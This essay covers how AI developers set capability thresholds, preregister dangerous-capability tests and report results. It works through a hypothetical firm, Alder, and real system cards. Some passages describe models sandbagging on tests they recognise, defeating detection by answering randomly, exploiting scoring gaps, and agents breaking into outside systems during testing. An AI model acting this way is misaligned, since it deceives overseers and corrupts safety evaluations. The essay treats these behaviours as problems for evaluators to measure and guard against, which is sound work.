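Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models are also more than a year old. But the trial may have made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they also relaxed the criterion for success in producing a virus, and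 they declared the change.

### Setting the test score and the safety margin

Since Alder cannot run a trial of 46,000 people, it has to rely on a proxy such as its laboratory questions. It assumes that a model that matches the specialists' average of 65% might be able to advise an attacker. Alder must then decide how far below 65% to set the test threshold.

Testers rarely draw out everything a model can do. Alder can estimate the shortfall by giving a second team several more weeks with an earlier model and seeing how much the score improves. Suppose it improves by 6 percentage points, and Alder uses that as its allowance. The allowance is valid only if the original testing was serious. Alder's model scored 13 points higher once it had a search tool, so testers who left that out would have underestimated the score by more than twice the allowance.

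Alder might allow another 5 points for improvement during the six months between release and its next test. Campos and colleagues recommend repeating tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. With more frequent tests, the allowance can be smaller. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them after a bad result, so it has to allow for years of improvement. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for such models halfway between non-expert and expert level. If non-experts score 25% on Alder's questions, that threshold would be 45%.

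Subtracting 11 points for elicitation and later improvement gives Alder a threshold of 54%. But those allowances are best guesses, so a model that scores 54% today has about an even chance of reaching 65% once people are using it. How much more to subtract depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Koessler and colleagues advise a larger margin when the harm is greater or harder to reverse.

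The table below assumes that the error in Alder's guess about the total improvement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that any model that reaches 65% is dangerous. The first column compares the harm from launching a dangerous model with the loss from holding back a safe one.

| Harm relative to the loss | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Test threshold |
|---|---|---|
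| 3 times | 25% | 51% |
| 13 times | 7% | 47% |
| 49 times | 2% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 39% |

Alder's 50% threshold suits a company that thinks launching a dangerous model is only about four times as bad as delaying a safe one. That ratio is hard to defend for an attack that could kill thousands of people. In Alder's favour, answering written questions is easier than advising an attacker, so many models that reach 65% would not be dangerous. The true margin is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

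A very low threshold also has a drawback. If every new model exceeds 39%, Alder can no longer use the test to tell them apart. The company would then do better to apply its strongest safeguards to all of them and spend the testing budget on checking that the safeguards work.

When models saturate a test, meaning that they score too high for the test to distinguish between them, there is also no margin that can support a rule-out. According to Hong and colleagues, leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet the models did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. If a model saturates a test, Alder has to find a harder one or act as though the model has reached the capability threshold. It can't use the laboratory trial for the rule-out instead, because the trial had little chance of detecting a doubling of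 the odds.

A model that recognises when it is being tested could score low on purpose. A wider margin offers little protection against this, since the model could aim for a score below any threshold. Raman and colleagues tentatively propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is well-intentioned. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could defeat this rule too, by answering at random when asked whether it is in a test.

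### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers should define acceptable risk in advance. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can instead show in another way that it meets the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

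Under the commitment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of the most advanced models specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, the large-scale risks such models may pose. They then determine whether a model's risks are acceptable and, on that basis, whether to continue developing, selling or using it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the criteria must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and be set before the assessment, so that a company cannot adjust its tolerance when a launch is due. The company should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

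The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also discourages reliance on weak tests. Its signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Alder could use its simple laboratory questions to clear a model that scored very low, but would need a stronger test for one that scored 57%.

However, CSET points out that each company still chooses how much risk it finds acceptable. The Code would stop Birch from choosing its standard after seeing the score, but Birch could comply by declaring in advance that any score below 80% is acceptable. If Birch had to disclose that threshold, outsiders could at least object to it.

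Most experts surveyed on the subject do not want companies to make this choice alone. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to experts in government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 of the 379 invited took part. The resulting paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), was a joint project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds and governments to enforce them. Many saw conflicts of interest as a problem, since a company may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below its limit.

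Participants did not agree on how to justify a threshold or how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The survey probably understates that doubt. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate and that their questions may have implied they were. Schuett is also one of Koessler's co-authors, so the survey is not fully independent of the case for risk thresholds, although its participants were free to disagree.

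Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues both think that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk, because the public bears the harm. There is also a practical argument for governments and developers to work out the capability threshold together, since neither could do it well without the other's information. Governments have intelligence on how many groups are attempting an attack and how competent they are, while developers know what their models can do and how people use them. In the worked example, a government is better placed to supply the two attempts a year and the 0.5% chance of success, and the company to estimate the factor by which its model would raise that chance.

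## Writing the test protocol and the decision rule before testing

Alder has chosen a scope and a 50% threshold, but its testers' choices can still determine whether the same model scores above or below that threshold. They decide how to word the prompts, how many attempts the model gets at each question, which answers get credit and when to stop testing. A test protocol fixes these choices before anyone sees a score. If Alder writes the protocol and the decision rule together and files them with a date that outsiders can check, it has preregistered its test, much as medical researchers preregister a trial.

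### Choices made after seeing the data

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured how much this kind of freedom increases false positives. They simulated studies of effects that did not exist, which by the usual standard should give a positive result 5% of the time. They let the simulated researchers choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first batch showed nothing, adjust for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Any one of these freedoms raised the rate to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. With similar freedom and real students, they produced the false finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people nearly a year and a half younger.

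Those researchers tried several analyses and kept the best. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that people who run only one analysis can have the same problem. If different data would have led them to a different analysis, their one result is still selected from many possible ones. They may never notice, because the analysis they chose seemed like the only sensible one at the time.

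Suppose Alder's model solves 21 of 40 tasks, or 52.5%. The surprised testers look through the 21 successes, find three tasks with faulty answer keys, and drop them. The score is now 18 out of 37, or 48.6%, and the model passes. All three faults are real, but nobody checked the 19 failures. If three of those tasks were faulty too, the right score is 18 out of 34, or 52.9%, which is above the threshold again. Alder can avoid this by having someone check every task before the model attempts any.

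### How often a dangerous model passes by luck

Take a model that truly solves 55% of tasks of some kind, meaning that it would score 55% on an endless supply of them. Alder gives it 40 and counts a score below 50%, which is 19 successes or fewer, as a pass. On average the model solves 22, but the count varies by chance. The probability of exactly *k* successes is the number of ways of choosing *k* tasks out of 40, multiplied by 0.55^k × 0.45^(40−k). Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 19 gives 21.3%. (In a spreadsheet, the formula is BINOM.DIST(19, 40, 0.55, TRUE).)

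Now suppose the testers try five configurations, such as five wordings of the prompt, and report only the lowest score. If the configurations are equally good and their results are independent, each has a 78.7% chance of scoring 50% or more. The chance that all five do is 0.787^5, or about 30%. The other 70% or so of the time, at least one score is below 50%, and the testers can report a pass.

The table compares this rule with some others. Its last column gives the chance of passing for a model that truly solves only 40% of tasks. Alder would want to clear such a model.

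| Rule for a pass | Model that truly solves 55% | Model that truly solves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration, fewer than 20 of 40 | 21% | 87% |
| Lowest of five, fewer than 20 of 40 | 70% | over 99% |
| Highest of five, fewer than 20 of 40 | 0.04% | 50% |
| One configuration, at most 14 of 40 | 0.9% | 32% |
| Lowest of five, at most 14 of 40 | 4% | 85% |
| One configuration, fewer than 200 of 400 | 2% | over 99% |

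Requiring at most 14 successes nearly eliminates lucky passes, but with a single configuration it also holds back two-thirds of the models that Alder should clear. Alder can avoid both errors by writing 400 tasks. Running the same 40 tasks ten times would not have the same effect, because the model may suit the 40 that the testers happened to write.

Surprisingly, the method in the fifth row, reporting the lowest of five scores with a limit of 14, is better at stopping the dangerous model than one run with a limit of 19, and almost as good at clearing the other. Five runs contain more information than one, so testers can report the lowest score if they declare that they are doing so and set the limit to suit. It is a mistake to apply a limit meant for one run to the lowest of five.

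Real configurations are not independent, since a model that fails a task with one prompt often fails it with the others, so the true figure for the second row is between 21% and 70%. Configurations also differ in quality, so the lowest score may only show which prompt was worst, whereas an attacker would look for the best one. The highest score is therefore more natural to report for a test of ability, but with only 40 tasks, using it would hold back half the models whose true solve rate is 40%.

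### Tasks, set-up and scoring

A protocol should start with the claim the test is meant to support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose experiment has failed. Alder's written questions are also indirect evidence, so Alder should claim only that its model cannot match specialists on such questions, and state separately why it thinks this matters for weapons.

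A score threshold means little until the answer format is fixed too, because the format can decide the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting problems in a format where the model picks one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models were therefore above 50% in the first format and below it in the second, and only the second showed clear progress from o1 to o3. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after o3's release, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

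The protocol should also fix the model version, its settings, and how hard the testers will try. A LessWrong post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, proposes that developers show their harness works at least as well as a public baseline. OpenAI did this for o1 by reporting the model's coding results in Agentless, a public harness. Alder can state the effort in staff time and name the baseline to match.

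The test protocol can leave the choice of prompts open. The testers can write a separate set of practice questions, try as many prompts and tools on them as they like, and use only the best set-up in the real test. This lets them explore without choosing among the scores that count.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. Five attempts may be the fair measure for breaking into a network, since an attacker can see which one worked. A novice who gets five different answers about a failed cell culture can't easily tell which is right, so one attempt is a more realistic test there.

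Tests of behaviour need different scoring. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as measuring whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be, not what the model can do. Anthropic points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" only means that it scored better on tests that someone built.

The reporter Caroline Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people in a crisis. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. It also recommends testing long conversations, since people often extract harmful information gradually.

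Suppose Alder's old model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while its new model refuses 98% and 30%. Either model could count as safer, depending on how Alder weighs the two figures, so Alder should fix the weights before it has the results.

Ryan reports that Anthropic's priorities are to define the measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic also asks researchers applying for its grants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. This is good advice about measurement, but a company could follow all of it and still launch regardless of the result, so it also needs a decision rule.

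### Combining tests and deciding when to stop

If Alder runs three tests, it has to decide in advance how to combine their results. Suppose each test has 40 tasks and a 50% threshold, and the results are independent. If Alder stops the launch when a model reaches the threshold on any one test, it launches only 1% of models that truly solve 55% of tasks, but it holds back 34% of models that truly solve 40%. If it stops the launch only when a model reaches the threshold on all three, it launches 51% of the first group and holds back 0.2% of the second. A team that hasn't chosen a rule in advance can see one bad score and two good ones and decide that the results are reassuring overall.

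Stopping rules need the same care. With a fixed set of 80 tasks, the model that truly solves 55% has about a 16% chance of passing by scoring below 50%. If the testers check the score after 40 tasks, stop if it is below 50%, and otherwise run the remaining 40 and count all 80, its chance of passing rises to 27%. This happens without anyone altering a score, because the testers accept a pass after 40 tasks but keep testing after a fail. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn asked researchers to fix their stopping rule before collecting data and to report it.

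In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes testing as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the release decision. This is how a company should make a model safer, but every retest is another chance to pass by luck. If the fixes do nothing and each test uses 40 new tasks, the 55% model has a 38% chance of passing by the second test and a 51% chance by the third. Alder should number its attempts, report all of them, and require more tasks or a lower score each time. It also needs new tasks for each retest, because a fix may have worked only on the old ones.

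Testers can check the results twice if they plan for it by setting both limits low enough to keep the total chance of passing by luck acceptable.

### Invalid runs and ambiguous results

Some runs are invalid because a server crashes, a search tool fails, or a question turns out to have been in the training data. Someone who cannot see the scores should use written criteria to decide which runs are invalid, and the testers should repeat all of those runs. If too many are invalid, perhaps more than 5%, Alder should treat the whole test as unfinished. A refusal isn't evidence of inability, so if a model declines to answer in a test of ability, the testers need to do more elicitation before they record a failure.

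Cheating is harder to classify. A model may exploit a gap in the scoring system to get marks without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found that the rate of such cheating across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so Alder can count the attempt as a success until it has closed the gap and repeated the task. Alder should also report the cheating to whoever is assessing the model's behaviour.

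The test itself may do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and began monitoring web-search tests in real time. Alder's model needs a search tool, so its protocol should name someone who watches the runs and can halt them.

A decision rule needs to specify what happens after an ambiguous result. If Alder clears a model at 14 successes or fewer and acts on the threshold at 20 or more, it also has to decide what to do at 15 to 19. If it launches models that score in that range, its real limit is 19, not 14. It could instead require a second, larger test, and treat the threshold as reached if that test is also ambiguous or there isn't time to finish it.

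Tests can become too easy to be informative. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A company can preregister a survey too, by writing down the question, choosing the people before they have tried the model, and stating how many would have to answer yes to change the conclusion. Those who prefer judgement to fixed scores could accept this, since the staff are still using their judgement.

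### What developers' rules and reports leave open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. Protocols for deciding whether to go ahead were among the stronger parts, with ten of the twelve frameworks scoring at least 50% on them. Yet the paper found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

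Anthropic's framework at the time left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, but did not make clear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. OpenAI's framework made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk, though its board could reverse them. None of the twelve frameworks set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

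The study graded documents, so a company with a vague framework may have strict internal rules, or the reverse. A framework also has to cover models that don't exist yet, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to specify 200 questions and a marking scheme. That detail belongs in a protocol for each model. If companies write such protocols, their system cards should show some trace of them.

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and the companies could have improved by copying one another. Gemini's report, for instance, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead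 of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked example questions and full details of elicitation, and none stated which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. STREAM calls such results falsification conditions, and also includes whether the company registered them in advance in its criteria. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the tests into a verdict. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally.

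The same gap seems to have persisted into late 2026, though three reports from one season, all published before the standard, can't show how the industry behaves now. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their biology work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have meant that it had. If the next model's figure is 25 days, Anthropic could defend concluding either that the model had reached the threshold or that it had not.

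Reed and colleagues ask only that companies publish a list of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk. The list would not bind them, because Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole while the science is young. Such a list would not have stopped Birch from launching, but customers and regulators would have seen that it launched despite a result on its own list, and could have asked why.

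### Where to lodge the document

A date is useful only if the company can't alter it later. Publishing the whole protocol would be simplest, but some of it could help attackers, and the questions would end up in training data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. It describes giving outside evaluators deep access instead, and has begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Evaluators with that access could hold a company's protocols and later report whether it had followed them.

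Outside evaluators could also use the written protocol and decision rule. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. That is much easier if the developer wrote down its claims before it had the results.

A company can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but changing a single comma in the file changes the string completely. When Alder releases the protocol a year later, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original. But a company could lodge five protocols with different thresholds and reveal only the convenient one. The holder therefore needs to know that each test has only one numbered protocol, and to hear about every test the company starts.

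### Recording deviations and exploratory findings

Testers will eventually have to depart from any protocol, for example because a supplier withdraws a tool or a question turns out to have two right answers. They should record in a dated log what they changed and why, who approved it, and whether anyone had seen scores by then. They should also report the result under both the original plan and the new one, if possible. Medical reporting guidelines also allow changes if researchers declare them.

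A change to the test made before anyone has seen a score needs little more than a good reason. After that, the approval it needs depends on whether it makes the test stricter or more lenient. A change that makes the test stricter can take effect at once. If dropping three questions would move the score from above the threshold to below it and so allow the launch, someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether to approve the change.

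Exploratory findings are things the testers notice that the protocol didn't cover. They may be the most valuable part of the work, but they are weaker evidence, because a team that looks at a hundred things will find something odd by chance. Alder should report them under a separate heading, with a rough count of the things the testers looked at, and confirm any important ones with new tasks. It should not use them to overturn a failed test. If the model scores 57% and the testers then notice that it did badly on questions about viruses, that justifies writing a virus test but not clearing the model on viruses.

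### Surprises, and training to the test

Many testers distrust fixed protocols because dangers may turn up where nobody planned to look. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's ability, since people using it freely may find approaches the evaluators never tried. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, similarly objects that an Anthropic tool prompted him to choose a test before he had read any of the conversations he wanted to evaluate. He thinks people should look at the data before deciding which tests to write.

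He is right about the order, and preregistration allows it. A team can spend months reading transcripts and trying out tasks, then freeze the protocol and run it on questions the model hasn't seen. It can also reserve some testing time for unplanned work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests with observation of models in real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, because each method misses things that the others find.

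Alder still has to decide how exploratory findings can affect the launch. It can let them delay a launch but never clear a model that failed the planned test. That gives any tester with a strange transcript some power to delay the launch, so the protocol should specify who reviews such findings and how quickly. The delay might be a week, which is a minor setback if the finding turns out to be serious.

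The second objection is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a known test, which improves its behaviour on the test more than elsewhere. But testers can fix the rule without showing anyone the questions. They can keep the questions from the training team, write new ones for each model, and lodge a hash of them before testing.

Secrecy helps less when the model recognises tests in general. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

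A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But a launch threshold depends on the score itself, and a test that ranks models correctly may still give scores that are too high or too low. Alder can add a check to its protocol that compares results on test tasks with results on realistic ones, and state how large a difference would make the test inconclusive. The check would miss a model that recognises both kinds of task as tests and behaves the same way in both.

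### A one-page protocol

The protocol below is for Alder's laboratory questions. It keeps the 50% threshold, though a company that gives more weight to the harm would set a lower threshold and recalculate the limits. With two sets of 200 questions, a model that truly solves 50% of such questions would pass less than 2% of the time over both stages, and one that truly solves 40% would pass about 96% of the time.

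| Item | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | Version 1, signed on 2 March; scored testing starts on 16 March |
| Claim | Without safeguards, the model cannot match specialists on written laboratory troubleshooting questions |
| Tasks | 400 new open-ended questions in two sets of 200; an outside biologist checks them all before testing, and the training team does not see them |
| Model | Final checkpoint with the search tool, at the highest reasoning effort, without safeguards; the team also reports a score with safeguards |
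| Elicitation | Three testers work for two weeks on 50 practice questions; only their best set-up goes forward, and it must at least match a named public harness |
| Runs | One scored attempt at each question |
| Scoring | Two specialists mark each answer right or wrong, with human answers mixed in; a third settles disagreements |
| Invalid runs | A reviewer who cannot see the scores applies the written criteria; testers repeat every invalid run; above 5%, the test is unfinished |
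| Pass | At most 83 correct out of the first 200 |
| Ambiguous | 84 to 99 correct: run the second set, and pass the model only if it has at most 176 correct out of 400 |
| Threshold reached | 100 or more correct, or no pass after the second set: withhold the model until a red team has tried for two weeks to extract weapons advice and failed |
| Other tests | The test on planning and buying materials has its own protocol; either test can stop the launch |
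| Who decides | The head of safety; only the board can overrule, in writing and before launch |
| Emergency stop | The engineer monitoring the search tool can halt any run |
| Exploration | One further week; findings can delay the launch but cannot clear the model, and the head of safety answers each one in writing within five working days |
| Deviations | A dated log, with results under both plans; the outside biologist approves any change made after someone has seen a score |
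| Lodged with | The outside biologist and an embedded evaluator, with the hash on Alder's website |

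## Signs that an evaluation is confirming a launch

Outsiders rarely see a protocol like Alder's. More often they have a system card, and sometimes a news report based on what staff said afterwards. They can still look for signs that the developer would have launched whatever the tests showed, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

### A launch date fixed before testing

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major launch under its new Preparedness Framework. Two months later, the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff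 to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that this was "not the best way to do it".

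The party is weak evidence that the evaluation was confirming a launch. A company can cancel a party, and, as the judges in *Metcalf* accepted, it can favor an outcome without committing to it. The plan for a bad result is more informative. In April, the representative agreed with company leaders that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The tests could therefore have changed which version launched, even though they were not expected to change the date.

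That was a sensible plan for a danger that had appeared only in the newest version. It would not have helped if the testers had found a danger they had previously overlooked, because the earlier version might have had it too. The plan also depended on people agreeing quickly about which results were alarming, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse them. But the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That looks more like a serious team short of time than one treating the tests as a formality. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

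In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times had become shorter still. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it said they had only days for evaluations that would normally take months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and found some of its concerning abilities only after two months. One person testing the new o3 model called the change "reckless".

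The complaints also covered which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI tested checkpoints that it later developed further, and gave only older, weaker models the extra training that can reveal whether a model could help make a biological weapon. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

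Automation and similarity to earlier models are good reasons for some of the difference in testing time. A script can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, and a model that differs little from a tested predecessor needs less new work. But if testers took two months to notice an ability in GPT-4, they may have spent much of that time working out what to look for, and a script does not speed that up.

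A short schedule makes it harder for a company to respond to a bad result, though it doesn't prove that the company would have ignored one. Developers could clear up much of the doubt by publishing three dates in the system card: when testers received the final model, when the last important result arrived, and when the company decided to launch. If the last two dates are a day apart, readers can ask what the company would have done with a result that needed a week to check.

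### Strong scores with no stated meaning

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported their tests for dangerous abilities. In his AI Lab Watch essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he found much the same gap as Reed and colleagues. The models often scored well, the companies concluded that the models were safe enough, and readers could not tell how the scores led to that conclusion.

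OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It said that one was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, and didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that they could. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores, so readers could not tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of the tests it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones it based its conclusion on.

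In DeepMind's cyber tests, by contrast, the scores were low enough to suggest that the models were not dangerous. Stein-Perlman still objected that DeepMind had given no threshold. The missing threshold matters more for readers of the next report, who will have to judge whether a higher score is still low enough.

He also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of a test of AI research skills, although METR had earlier got 0.51 on the same part with the previous model. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on its one test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to give the model several attempts. If a company publishes only the lower figure, that figure may reflect its testing method more than the model's ability.

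A developer can reach a correct conclusion from an evaluation that doesn't support it, as Meta did with its cyber tests. Meta inferred from low scores that its model was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model had no dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests had not shown this and would probably have cleared a more dangerous model too.

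He thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. This is often easy for a single test, but it is harder for a conclusion that draws on a dozen tests of different quality, as Anthropic's more recent reports show.

### Whether the 2026 system cards answer this

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 does much of what Stein-Perlman asked for. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had preregistered that it would be concerned if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but there was no plan that most graders considered highly creative or likely to work. Readers can see which result would have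 counted against the model and that it did not occur.

Many of the other biology thresholds no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which experts average 22%. It was also Anthropic's first model to pass the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached CBRN-4, the company's next biological threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion more on the trials and on a panel of experts who probed the model, and it gave no rule for combining their findings.

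Anthropic changed the threshold for one of the trials, in which experts used the model to help write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. A lower count is more worrying. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered this to 1.8 because it believed the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol in the real world.

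| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures | Distance above 4.5 | Distance above 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both the old and new limits. But it would clear a later model that averaged three failures, and Anthropic made it when scores were getting close to the old limit. Anthropic's reason may well be right, since a protocol with four critical failures probably would not work. In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not say whether it made the change before it had the new results. The different time limits also make it hard to tell whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor or its users just had a day less.

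Anthropic calls this rule-out less clear than it would like. It says it has a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack and which abilities would help them, partly because it lacks access to the relevant information. That is a fair answer to Stein-Perlman, because a company that doesn't know how a score translates into danger cannot give an exact score that would change its mind. But it can still name a result that would make it stop and ask someone who knows more, such as a government agency.

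Other developers have described their thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes a model at the Critical cyber level as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that Google's model had reached an alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level above it. Two levels give readers a better idea of how close a model is to the critical level than a statement that it is safe. Readers would learn more if they knew which scores correspond to each level. This information was still missing in late 2026, when Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 named no figure that would have been too high.

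### A staff survey in place of saturated tests

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep pace. Anthropic had planned to rule out this ability with automated tests, because a model that failed them could not do the job. By late 2025 its models were passing most of the tests.

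The table shows some of the evidence in Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first three rows are automated tests.

| Evidence | Threshold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a set of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of code | 100 times | 252 times | 427 times (190 with the standard harness) |
| Share of complex test cases handled by a compiler the model wrote | 90% | 69% | 66% |
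| Staff who thought the model could do the job | Under half for Opus 4.5; none set for Opus 4.6 | 0 of 18 | 5 of 16 at first, reported as 0 of 16 |

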